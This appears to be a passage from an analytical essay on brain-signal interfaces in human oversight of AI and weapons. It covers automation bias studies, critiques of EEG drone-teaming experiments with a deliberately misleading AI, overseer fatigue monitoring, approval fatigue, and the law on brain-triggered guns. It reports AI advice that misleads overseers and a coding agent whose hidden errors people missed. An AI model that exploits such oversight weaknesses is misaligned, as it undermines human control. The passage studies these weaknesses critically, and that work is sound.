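People can also ratify a response after it occurs. The analyst opens the flagged image, sees a launcher and confirms the flag as her own. If she looked properly and was free to say no, she has now made a judgment. The brain response drew her attention to the image, as a colleague's tip might have.

In contract law, a company that ratifies a deal an employee made without permission is bound as if it had given permission at the start. But ratification can't change whether the company considered the deal before the employee signed. This hardly matters for a diverted suitcase. It matters more for a missile strike, because someone can accept the decision as their own afterwards, but rejecting it then would be too late to save anyone.

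People can also easily approve a response later for bad reasons. A screener who has just heard that a bag held a gun will claim the flag as her own judgment, and one who has heard that it held a hair dryer will blame the software. To find out whether she endorses the response, someone should show her the image without telling her the result. If she approves every flag from an hour's viewing with one click, she can at most be endorsing the policy, since she hasn't reviewed the images individually.

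### The thoughtless button press

None of this makes a button press trustworthy. The reviewer who clears the eleventh bag without looking isn't responding to reasons either, and a careful brain-based system might well be more accurate. The difference is that the reviewer could have looked at the bag and responded to reasons before pressing the button.

The reviewer knows that pressing the button tells the system "this bag is harmless", and could have taken another three seconds or not pressed it at all. We can therefore ask the reviewer to justify the press, and answering "I wasn't looking" would be admitting carelessness. Scanlon holds that people can be criticized for negligence even when they made no conscious decision, because negligence often consists in failing to consider whether the situation called for care. It makes little sense to call a P300 careless, although a viewer can carelessly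 stop watching the stream.

A press can also fail to be an answer. If the reviewer's elbow hits the button, the reviewer can say "I didn't mean to press it", and a sensible system will let them withdraw the press. The same movement can be deliberate or accidental, so the movement itself can't be what makes a press a judgment. People can also use a brain response as an answer, as they do when they write with a P300 speller.

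A fast human action has an advantage over a signal extracted from the brain only if the person can realistically act differently. A reviewer who has 300 milliseconds for each bag, or whose manager punishes every refusal, has a button to press but very little opportunity to choose otherwise.

### Four tests

A narrower version of the argument against brain signals still holds. An evoked response can be sensitive to some reasons, and people can adopt it in advance or approve it later. But unless the system gives them a way to do either, the response takes effect without their judgment of the case. This leads to four tests for any particular system.

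The first is whether the content of the signal matches the question. A P300 may reflect whether a bag looks like what the person was told to find, when the system needs their judgment on whether to open it. Even a highly accurate decoder would then fail this test, because the signal it decodes is about a different question.

It also matters whether the person could know about the signal and its use. The viewer must at least know what effects their brain responses have. To judge a particular flag, they must also be able to find out which image produced it.

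The third test is whether the person could reject the signal before it takes effect. The person needs enough time, a working way to stop the machine, and enough information to see why they might want to stop it. A veto shouldn't count if using it takes unusual speed or courage.

The final consideration is whether the person had authority over the signal's use, such as the freedom to refuse the headset, limit it to certain images, or switch it off. Someone who had no say over any of this is supplying data for another person's policy.

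The theories above support different tests, though none of the philosophers proposed them for brain-computer interfaces. The table shows what each theory would require before a response could count as the person's own in that theory's sense.

| Theory | Content fits the question | Person could know | Person could reject it | Person has authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arpaly | Yes, it must respond to the relevant reasons | No | No | No |
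| Scanlon and Smith | Yes, it must reflect what the person takes to be a reason | No | No | No |
| Fischer | Yes, through responsiveness to reasons | Yes | No, but other reasons must be able to change the result | No |
| Frankfurt | Not directly | Yes, to take a view of the response | For free will, but not for responsibility | The person must want the response to be effective |
| Bratman | Through the person's policy | Yes | Yes, to be self-governing at the time | The policy must be the person's own |

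Arpaly, Scanlon and Smith require the least because they mainly ask when an action or attitude reflects well or badly on someone, and even unnoticed attitudes can do so. Fischer denies that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. These theories alone therefore don't justify requiring a veto in every oversight system. The better argument for a veto comes from the purpose of oversight, since a supervisor who can't refuse is of little use, however well the flags reflect their character.

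Passing all four tests shows that a person had a real opportunity to make a judgment, but it doesn't prove that they made one, because someone with time, knowledge and authority may still not pay attention. Zander and colleagues' participants had no such opportunity. The analyst who freely adopted the headset passes if her flags go to a review list, but fails if they operate a weapon before she can check them. Someone using a P300 speller can pass all four tests, because they want a particular letter, know how the machine will select it, can correct a mistake before anyone reads the message, and can stop at any time.

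## Brain signals as a check on people misled by an AI

An overseer can pass all four tests and still get the answer wrong, and bad advice from an AI makes this more likely. The case for using brain signals is strongest here. If people repeat an AI's mistakes in their answers while their brains still respond to what they saw, a decoder could warn that something is wrong even when the whole team agrees.

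Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows the advice is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

### How often people miss an AI's mistakes

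Experts can also be misled by an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%.

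In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI gradually breaks down. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten sounds, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Only six reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, though 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

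Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment, but the participants became less confident in them. Their final answers were only 52% correct in the last block, so they often gave up a right answer.

Software developers have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write programs with a coding agent that sometimes made a mistake the automatic checks didn't catch. People missed 43 of the 71 hidden mistakes, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

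How often people miss errors in AI output varies a lot with the people and the task. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations they saw. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on the AI's advice. In a study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

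Adding more overseers may not help, because a misleading AI pushes them all toward the same error. If nine people judge independently, their majority vote is right 73% of the time when each person is right 60% of the time, but only 34% of the time when each is right 43.5% of the time. A misled team needs a source of information that the AI has not influenced.

### Drone operators with a misleading AI

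*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, published in November 2025, tests whether brain signals could be that source. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded the work, and one of its researchers is a co-author.

Seventeen people wore a virtual-reality headset and a 32-electrode EEG cap. They watched the view from a simulated drone as it flew over a landscape with objects on the ground. When an object came into view, a coloured marker appeared over it, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. The participants knew the AI could be wrong. They had two and a half seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target", and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In half the blocks, the scene was dark, which made the objects harder to recognise and increased the workload.

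For each person, the researchers trained a decoder on the EEG from the 800 milliseconds after the marker appeared. They then combined the recorded answers and decoder outputs of different people as if those people had worked in teams of up to eight. The table shows the accuracy of teams of eight in the dark scenes.

| How the team decides | All trials | Trials with a wrong AI cue |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89.4% | 42.6% |
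| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 91.1% | 54.4% |
| Brain scores only | 91.4% | 68.3% |
| Stated confidence and brain scores combined | 93.3% | 63.2% |
| Best individual in the team | 91.0% | 82.6% |

When the AI was wrong, switching from a majority vote to brain scores raised accuracy by almost 26 percentage points. Adding the operators' answers back made the result worse, as one would expect if the AI had corrupted those answers but not the brain signals.

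The best individual did better still, although the researchers had predicted that the brain-only teams would do best. A real team can't easily use this result, because it would have to know beforehand which member would resist the AI.

*Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity* provides some independent support for the general idea. In the study, 25 people tried to recognise speakers from real and cloned voices. The clones partly fooled them, but their brain activity still carried information about whether a voice was cloned. The brain can therefore register a difference that people don't reliably report, though the study doesn't show that a decoder could correct their answers one voice at a time.

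### A few hundred answers behind millions of decisions

The drone study simulated its teams, and the people in them never worked together. The researchers calculated what every possible team drawn from the 17 people would have decided, including 24,310 teams of eight. This produced more than 11.7 million decisions across the study.

The number of separate answers is far smaller. The published accuracies imply that the AI's cue was wrong in roughly 25 of the 150 dark trials. With 17 operators, the columns for wrong cues are based on a little over 400 answers. Each answer counts in 11,440 different teams of eight, so simulating more teams adds almost no evidence about how the results would differ with other people or objects.

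Offline simulation is still a reasonable way to test a new method with few resources, and remote operators may well contribute to a shared decision without talking to one another. However, members of a real team could ask why a colleague disagreed or notice together that the AI kept making the same mistake, but they could also persuade the only person who was right to change their mind.

### What the decoder may have learned

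The decoder in the 2025 study learned from examples labelled by whether the operator's answer was right or wrong, not by whether a target was present. A team vote needs "target" or "non-target" from each member, and the paper doesn't explain how the decoder's predictions became votes. The natural way would be to keep the operator's answer when the decoder predicts it is right and reverse it when the decoder predicts it is wrong. If so, the "brain-only" votes still depended on the button presses.

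A decoder could do fairly well at this without any information about the object. When operators had very low confidence and the AI was wrong, only about 31% of their answers were correct, while the decoder was right about 68% of the time. But with only two options to choose from, reversing every one of those answers would have been right about 69% of the time. A decoder that detected only that the operator was struggling could therefore have matched this result, and a rule based on the confidence rating might have matched it too.

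The training procedure raises another doubt. The researchers chose the decoder's input features using only training data, which avoids one common error. But they then applied each person's finished decoder to all of that person's trials, apparently including some it was trained on, and a decoder usually does better on those.

The AI's cue is also a problem because the recording starts when the coloured marker appears. The misled operators' brains still responded differently to targets and non-targets, which the paper takes as a "truth signal" preserved in the visual part of the brain. But whenever the AI was wrong, every target had a blue marker and every non-target had a red one, so the difference could be a response to the colours. Comparing these trials with trials where the AI was right would be one way to check, because a response to the colour should reverse while a response to the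 object should stay the same.

Colour alone probably can't explain the decoder's accuracy, though. The AI was usually right, so a decoder that had learned to match red with "target" would have done worse than chance on trials where the cue was wrong.

The paper's explanation of what the decoder used is not consistent either. In one passage, the most useful features in the dark scenes are signs of mental effort at the front of the brain. Elsewhere, they are visual signals at the back and sides of the head about 270 milliseconds after the marker appears. The features listed in the methods are only averages, peaks and similar summaries of the whole recording, so a decoder built this way would have had no separate feature for the signal at 270 milliseconds. The accuracy figures could be right even if the explanation is wrong, but what a system should do with the signal depends on whether it reflects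 what the operator saw or how hard they were working.

### A fast AI and a slow AI

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, the same team (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) then compared two AIs on the dark version of the drone task. One gave its advice immediately and was right 78% of the time, and the other waited 900 to 1,600 milliseconds and was right 90% of the time.

When the fast AI was wrong, individual operators were right 50.2% of the time. Teams of eight, with faster answers counting for more, reached 74.1%, and adding brain scores raised this to 81.8%. When the slow AI was wrong, individuals were right 61.1% of the time, and teams of eight reached 100% without brain signals. The brain scores helped smaller teams, raising the accuracy of teams of four from 85.9% to 92.8%.

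Baker and colleagues conclude that people blindly follow a fast cue, while a slow one gives them time to form their own view. This is plausible, but the two AIs also differed in accuracy, so timing may not be the only cause of the difference. The 100% figure is based on few cases, since an AI that is right 90% of the time gives a wrong cue in only about 15 of 150 trials.

The paper describes its sample in exactly the same terms as the 2025 study, as 17 people left from an initial 20, ten of them women, with a mean age of 24.2. It may well not be a replication with new people. The data are not public because of restrictions from Dstl, but other researchers can request access.

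This time, the decoder learned only from trials that the operator had answered correctly, to keep it from learning people's mistakes. But in those trials, the right answer is always the same as the button the person pressed, so the decoder could have learned to detect either one. In the fast condition, the colour of the marker would also have matched the right answer in about 86% of those trials.

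The software also searched three parts of the session and five ranges of reaction times for the combination in which each person's brain signals were easiest to classify. If a decoder were only guessing, with 50 trials per combination and independent results, the best of the 15 combinations would still score about 62% on average. The ranges overlap, so the real effect would be smaller. The reported scores come from trials that the decoder had not trained on, but the paper doesn't specify whether the researchers also kept those trials out of this search.

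For the fast AI, the software mostly chose trials in which people responded within 0.8 seconds. The EEG recording also lasted 0.8 seconds, so it would have included the button press in those trials. This makes it hard to accept that the decoder was reading the brain before the person had decided.

The slow AI gives the better evidence, for a reason the paper overlooks. The paper says the decoder picked up the conflict people felt when the late advice contradicted what they had seen. But the recording ended 800 milliseconds after the marker appeared, at least 100 milliseconds before the advice arrived, so the decoder can't have picked up a reaction to it. The decoder also can't have read the colour of the cue, which makes its 75.8% accuracy more convincing evidence that it measured what people had seen for themselves.

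### Asking for the answer first

If the useful information is there before the AI gives its advice, the system could ask people for their answers at that point. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, participants' first answers were better than their final ones once the AI had started to fail. A hospital could have kept the first answers and flagged every case in which someone changed their answer, without recording brain signals.

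Asking people to answer first does not reliably stop them from following bad advice. In Schlicker and colleagues' study, answering first made no overall difference to accuracy, and in the last block the people who had done so did worse. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, found a benefit from answering first. But even when people go on to follow bad advice, their first answer gives the system a record that the AI could not have influenced.

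The drone studies didn't compare brain signals with a first answer given before the person sees the AI's advice. Brain signals would have an advantage over a first answer if the advice has to appear at the same time as the object, or if there is no time to answer twice. The fast AI comes closest to that situation, but its brain data are also the hardest to interpret because of the colour of the cue and the button press.

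### Monitoring attention, fatigue and workload

A more modest use of brain signals is to check whether people are in a fit state to answer, without changing their answers. An EEG monitor might detect that an overseer is tired, distracted or overloaded, and the system could then slow down or bring in someone else.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring brain signals would catch automation bias. In *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues (2024) used EEG to measure the mental workload of 34 people who made decisions with advice from an AI. Participants relied on the AI appropriately when their workload was low but tended to rely on it too much when their workload was high. Explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference in either case.

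The reported accuracy of such monitors depends heavily on how researchers test them. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (2025), by researchers from Liverpool John Moores University, Dstl and a French aerospace institute, used recordings from 74 people doing a memory task. Participants watched a series of letters or numbers and had to notice when one matched the item a set number of steps earlier. More steps meant a higher workload.

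Each level of difficulty lasted for a block of time, and EEG drifts as people get sleepy or the cap shifts. If a researcher trains a decoder on some seconds of a block and tests it on others from the same block, the decoder can score well by recognising the block and may learn little about workload. This mixing raised accuracy by up to 30.4 percentage points compared with a test in which the decoder learned from an early part of the recordings and classified later parts. In that more realistic test, decoders often did no better than chance.

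The problem is easy to miss in published work. The same paper cites a review in which 93% of studies named their testing method, but only 25% detailed how they had divided the data.

Newer studies also show a drop in accuracy when decoders are tested on new people or on a different day. *Practical flow state detection* (2026) used EEG headbands to detect flow, a state of absorbed concentration. Accuracy was 97% when the training and test data were mixed, and at most 82.75% for people the decoder had never seen. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) trained decoders to detect when passengers perceived danger, then tested them on a different day. The best decoder had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, and the others scored between 0.54 and 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5.

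Averages can also hide large differences between people. In *ProtoGIB-Workload*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the workload of air traffic controllers. Their model was right 82% of the time when they trained and tested it on the same people, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. EEGNet, a widely used older model, reached 49% on the same recordings. Pušica, Mijović and colleagues (2025) point out in their review of the field, *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*, that figures like these are hard to compare because there is no standard task.

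Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 77% of an overseer's inattentive minutes and 77% of their attentive ones. If the overseer is inattentive for ten minutes out of every hundred, the monitor will give about eight correct warnings and 21 false ones. That many false warnings may be acceptable if a warning only leads to an earlier break, but the monitor would be a poor basis for discarding someone's decisions or disciplining them.

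Simpler measures may work as well as brain signals. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded programmers' heart rate, breathing and eye movements, but none of these reliably distinguished the mistakes people caught from those they missed. Time was much more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent more of that time without typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. The study didn't include EEG, so a brain signal might still have added something.

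*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests other checks that need no brain recording, such as measuring whether an overseer disagrees with the AI less often as a shift goes on. It also suggests rotating people between tasks and sharing long jobs among several overseers. An employer can do both without knowing who is tired. Brain monitoring may still help in jobs where people rarely press anything, but Live Science's *'Neuroergonomics' aims to monitor workers' brains to boost productivity. Is that... okay?* warns that the readings could affect a worker's job or insurance.

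### Evidence about the judge

A reading of fatigue or workload may show that an overseer's answer is less reliable than usual, but it doesn't supply a better one. Similarly, a judge falling asleep during a trial is a good reason to hear the case again, but it isn't evidence of whether the defendant is guilty.

The 2025 drone study uses evidence about the operator as evidence about the object. Its decoder learned to predict whether an operator's answer was right, and the simulated teams then used its output as a vote on the object. With only two options, doubt about one answer supports the other. But if a medical scan could show any of twenty conditions, knowing that the doctor is probably wrong would still leave nineteen other possibilities.

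Some brain responses seem to reflect a person's disagreement with an AI. In the experiment reported in *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, people chose what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident and then saw a supposed AI's choice, which either matched theirs or didn't. But the computer already had their choice, so it could detect a mismatch without brain signals by comparing the two. Trust is harder to measure because, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, no brain response is specific to it. Researchers have to infer trust from changes in how people process the AI's outputs and errors.

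### When the brain score and the answer conflict

An operator may say that an object is not a target when the decoder's output is "target". Neither should automatically take priority. The operator may have followed a misleading cue or noticed something after the recording ended, and the decoder's output may reflect either what the operator saw or noise from a loose electrode. Someone has to decide in advance how the system will handle such disagreements.

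Under the simplest rule, the brain score overrides the answer. In the dark scenes of the 2025 study, this would have raised accuracy over all trials from 89.4% to 91.4% for teams of eight, but lowered it from 84.5% to 81.2% for pairs. The rule helps when the AI is wrong and does harm when the AI is right, so its value depends on the AI's error rate. The published figures imply that the rule breaks even at an error rate of about 10% for teams of eight and about 32% for pairs. Below those rates, overriding people would cause more mistakes than it prevented.

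An override also takes the decision away from the operator, who can't reject the score before it takes effect.

Combining the brain score with the person's answer seems gentler, and it gave the best overall accuracy in the 2025 study, where each counted for half. Suppose the operator says "non-target" with a confidence of 0.6, and the decoder's output is "target" with a score of 0.8. She then contributes 0.3 for "non-target" and 0.4 for "target", so on balance the system counts her as voting for the answer she rejected, and she might never find out. If the team's total is tied, the study's rule is to choose "target", which would be an alarming default for an armed drone.

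A weighted score could still work for low-stakes sorting or for ranking cases that people will review later. For a final decision, the operator should at least be able to see how the system counted her answer.

The third design uses a conflict as a reason to look again. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* proposes a similar design in which the brain signal would act as a second opinion and prompt the team to reconsider. The operator or a colleague would still make the decision. None of the experiments tested whether such a prompt would lead people to correct their mistakes.

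The prompts could be frequent. Suppose operators make 1,000 decisions with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. Suppose also that, as in the fast condition, they are right 87% of the time when the AI is right and half the time when it is wrong. If the decoder is right 70% of the time, whether or not the operator is right, it will disagree with operators in about 359 cases, and they will have made a mistake in about 104 of these. The prompts would flag 70% of all mistakes, but more than two thirds of the prompts would interrupt someone who was right.

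People get used to prompts like these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users who see many confirmation requests start approving them without looking. Even a useful warning may quickly lose its effect. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers caught 50% of hidden mistakes when the AI had visibly failed in the task just before. If a task with correct code came in between, they caught only one in eleven, although this comparison involves few people.

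A prompt that reads "your brain disagrees with your answer" would be hard to resist, and people would end up deferring to the decoder as well as the AI. It would be safer to show the object again without the AI's cue or the decoder's output, and ask for a new answer. The system should also repeat some cases at random. Otherwise, operators will soon learn that a repeated image means the decoder disagreed with them, and change their answer without looking.

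## Human control over weapons triggered by brain signals

A gun that fired on an operator's first brain response would take away her chance to look again and change her answer. No armed force appears to have fielded such a gun. DARPA's prototypes flagged images and possible threats but did not fire at anything. In a 2025 post for a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Cambridge researcher Gielas describes military brain-computer interfaces as an "impending reality". According to the blog's introduction, the United States and China are already testing them in the field, but the post doesn't describe anyone firing a weapon with one.

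The ambition to control weapons with brain signals goes back at least two decades. Koecke cites a 2005 patent application, linked to DARPA and Duke University, for a device that reads neural signals. The application lists weapons among the things the device might control.

Lawyers therefore have to apply the law to an imagined weapon. They have good reason to start early, because states are supposed to review a new weapon during its development.

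### The rules on choosing targets

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has three main rules on targeting. They are set out in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction allows attacks on enemy fighters and military objects, and on civilians only while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under the rule on precautions, armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, do what is feasible to check that a target is military, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

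Article 36 of the protocol also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider how soldiers would normally use the weapon and whether they could follow the targeting rules while using it. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its Department of Defense reviews whether new weapons are lawful. According to Koecke, the targeting rules bind every state as customary law, and the duty to review weapons arguably does too.

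None of these rules mentions meaningful human control, and people who use the phrase disagree about how much control is enough. Koecke treats it as shorthand for whether people can apply the targeting rules through a particular weapon. On this view, a lack of human control makes a weapon unlawful only if nobody can otherwise limit its strikes to lawful targets.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

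The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an earlier government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level suits every case. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for copying the phrase from its 2012 directive instead of clarifying it.

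The directive's glossary defines "operator" and "target selection" but not "human judgment", so it leaves unclear whether a brain signal counts as such judgment. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Suppose a soldier's brain responds to a man with a rifle, and that response triggers a gun. The gun is semi-autonomous if the response counts as the soldier's selection, and autonomous if it doesn't, because the machine has then selected the man.

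The distinction matters in practice because most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, whereas semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review. A developer who wanted to avoid the delay would therefore want the brain response to count as a selection. But the directive also requires the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to keep control over "the decision to select individual targets". A soldier who can't tell which image will set off the gun doesn't control that decision, so "autonomous" is the better label, even though the soldier's brain is involved in every shot.

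Other requirements in the directive would also be difficult for such a gun to meet. The controls must make clear which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform, but a soldier whose brain response fires the gun hasn't performed an action in the ordinary sense. The weapon must also complete its attacks in a way that fits the operator's intentions, which is hard to guarantee if it fires before the operator has formed an intention about the target.

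The directive's text from January 2023 may since have changed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and review it every year after that. In a letter to the defence secretary that June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if a revision limited operators' ability to exercise human judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update of the definitions, which people read in conflicting ways.

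Congress may keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" whatever the Pentagon does. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require such judgment by law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A brain-triggered gun might meet this second requirement more easily, because a commander can accept responsibility for a weapon without controlling its individual shots.

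### The UN talks of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted them to start negotiating binding rules by the end of 2026. In *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, Travers (2026) described the conference scheduled for 16 to 20 November in Geneva as a chance to discuss what such rules could contain.

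The UN arms conference ran a day over and ended without a commitment to binding rules. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

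No treaty defines meaningful human control, and people still argue about the standard. Even a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover weapons triggered by brain signals. A government could say that its weapon has a person in the loop because a soldier's brain starts every shot. To cover these weapons, the drafters would need to specify what the person has to do.

### Koecke's two guns

Koecke tries to answer that question with existing law. The article's hypothetical example is an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun and a 360-degree camera. A soldier controls the gun remotely through a brain implant.

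In Mode A, which uses an active interface, the soldier looks around through the camera, finds a target and decides to attack. The soldier then imagines pushing a button with the right hand, and the decoder turns the imagined movement into a command to fire.

In Mode B, the soldier looks for lawful targets in a rapid stream of images, and the gun fires as soon as the soldier's brain responds to one. The soldier can disconnect from the system at any time, but doesn't decide on any particular shot.

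Koecke concludes that Mode A is lawful and that Mode B would be unlawful whatever the circumstances of the battle. Some steps in the argument are much stronger than others.

The first step is to include the soldier in the weapons review. Koecke defines a weapon system broadly, so that it includes the people it needs to work. Anyone can fire a captured rifle, but the gun on the vehicle is useless without the soldier whose brain is connected to it. The soldier is therefore part of the weapon system, but keeps the usual legal status of a combatant. Gielas warns that implants could lead people to see soldiers as weapons or as biological "platforms".

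Koecke's conclusion doesn't really depend on this step. The decoder and its link to the gun are new military equipment, so they would need a review even if the soldier counted only as their user.

### The man who shot a wolf

Koecke next turns to distinction, using an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. A man without a uniform fires a rifle near an army platoon. He looks like an attacker, but he has just killed a wolf that took one of his goats.

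A soldier using Mode A can hesitate, watch what the man does next and notice the dead wolf. In Mode B, the sight of a man firing a rifle could be enough to set off the gun. The soldier can't foresee or control whether it will fire at that moment.

The example also shows why a more accurate decoder wouldn't solve the problem. If the soldier is looking for armed men, his brain's response to the goat owner is correct, because the goat owner is armed. Whether the goat owner may lawfully be shot depends on what he is doing and why, and one frame may not show either. Telling the soldier to look for "lawful targets" instead wouldn't add that information to the frame.

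Even the simpler task of finding guns produces errors. Koecke cites a 2017 US Army Research Laboratory study in which people viewed images in rapid succession and had to engage anyone with a gun and spare anyone without one. The median error rate was between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up. Suppose a soldier sees 100 people, five of them armed, and the 5% rate applies to both groups. The brain-triggered weapon would shoot nearly five armed people and nearly five unarmed ones, so about half the people it shot would be unarmed.

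### Whether proportionality needs words

Proportionality is harder because an attacker has to estimate the harm to civilians and the military advantage, then decide whether the harm is excessive compared with the advantage. Noll (2014), in *Weaponising neurotechnology*, argues that people can apply the law of war only if the thinking takes place in a single human being and is tied to language. Weapons that use brain signals spread the thinking across people and machines and leave almost no role for language. In Koecke's account of the argument, a soldier who assesses proportionality must use reason and go through an inner dialogue.

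Koecke replies that soldiers under fire also apply the law without putting it into words. The Red Cross's commentary on the protocol allows a "fairly broad margin of judgment" and calls proportionality a matter of common sense and good faith. A soldier might therefore be able to judge proportionality subconsciously. Koecke objects to Mode B because the soldier couldn't guide, predict or veto the result.

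The reply rebuts the claim that soldiers must talk themselves through every shot. An experienced soldier can see children in a doorway and hold fire without forming a sentence, much as a radiologist can recognise a tumour at a glance. But the reply doesn't rebut a weaker version of Noll's point, that language connects the soldier's quick judgment to orders, training and later investigation. The soldier who held fire can say afterwards that there were children in the doorway, and a superior can say beforehand that a particular bridge isn't worth ten civilian lives.

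Koecke may also concede too much about what the brain signal can show. Even if a soldier's brain weighs civilian harm against military advantage within half a second, the decoder would still have to pick up the result. A decoder trained to recognise targets may well give similar scores to an enemy fighter alone in a field and the same fighter beside three children, although the law may permit an attack only in the first case.

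Armed forces divide responsibility between superiors who give orders and subordinates who carry them out. Noll argues that spreading thought across people and machines makes this division unstable. Gielas similarly worries that investigators of a killing could find it hard to tell whether the soldier intended it, the equipment malfunctioned, or the decoder misread an ambiguous signal.

### Why Koecke doesn't accept a test record

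A defender of Mode B could suggest testing it in a simulation. Soldiers' brain responses would pick the targets, and the soldiers would then review each case and decide consciously. If the two choices almost always matched, commanders could predict that the gun would fire only where the soldier would have chosen to fire. Lawyers who think that human control during design and testing can be enough would judge the weapon by these results.

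Koecke rejects this because the duty to take constant care continues after testing ends. Armed forces must keep taking feasible precautions during operations, and one obvious precaution is to let the same soldier decide consciously. Koecke holds that Mode B could at best follow the targeting rules as well as Mode A. Choosing Mode B would therefore expose civilians to an avoidable risk.

The exception would be a military need for speed so great that conscious decisions were no longer feasible. Koecke gives two reasons why speed doesn't justify Mode B. If the law forbids Mode B, it also forbids the enemy to use it, so neither side falls behind. And an army that speeds up the fighting by using Mode B can't cite that speed to justify using it.

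The first reason is weak in practice, because an enemy might ignore the law or use a fully automated weapon instead. The pressure for speed is also real. Critics raised that problem at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Speed is a poor argument for Mode B. The brain responds 250 to 500 milliseconds after an image appears, and vision software can process many camera frames in that time. Koecke's description of this response as much faster than any computer could manage is therefore wrong for ordinary object recognition. An army that cared only about speed would leave the soldier out. An army would choose Mode B only if it thought the soldier recognised something the software missed, and it would then have to explain why the soldier shouldn't get time to think.

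The test also has a limitation that Koecke doesn't discuss. If a soldier's brain responses and later decisions agreed on 3,000 images in a row, engineers could be about 95% confident that the two disagree less than once in a thousand images, but only for images like those in the test. The test won't include a man who has just shot a wolf unless someone thought to add him. Even then, the soldier who reviews the picture later may make the same mistake, because the wolf is outside the frame. Agreement would show that the soldier's first response matched a second look at the same evidence, but both could still be wrong about the law.

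### The missing veto

After rejecting testing alone, Koecke adopts the view of most scholars in the debate that the operator must at least be on the loop. The doubtful part of Mode B is the soldier's own brain response, so the soldier would have to supervise that response.

Koecke uses a model by Jonathan Kwik to find out what such supervision involves. Kwik compared many accounts of meaningful human control and drew three elements from them. The table lists the two parts of the third element separately.

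| Element | What the soldier must be able to do | Does Mode B allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Follow the mission, know what sets off the gun, and know when their own responses tend to be wrong | Yes, after testing and training |
| Weaponeering | Decide whether the weapon suits the situation and use it only then | Yes |
| Context control: settings | Adjust limits during the mission, such as how many targets the gun may shoot in a given time | Yes |
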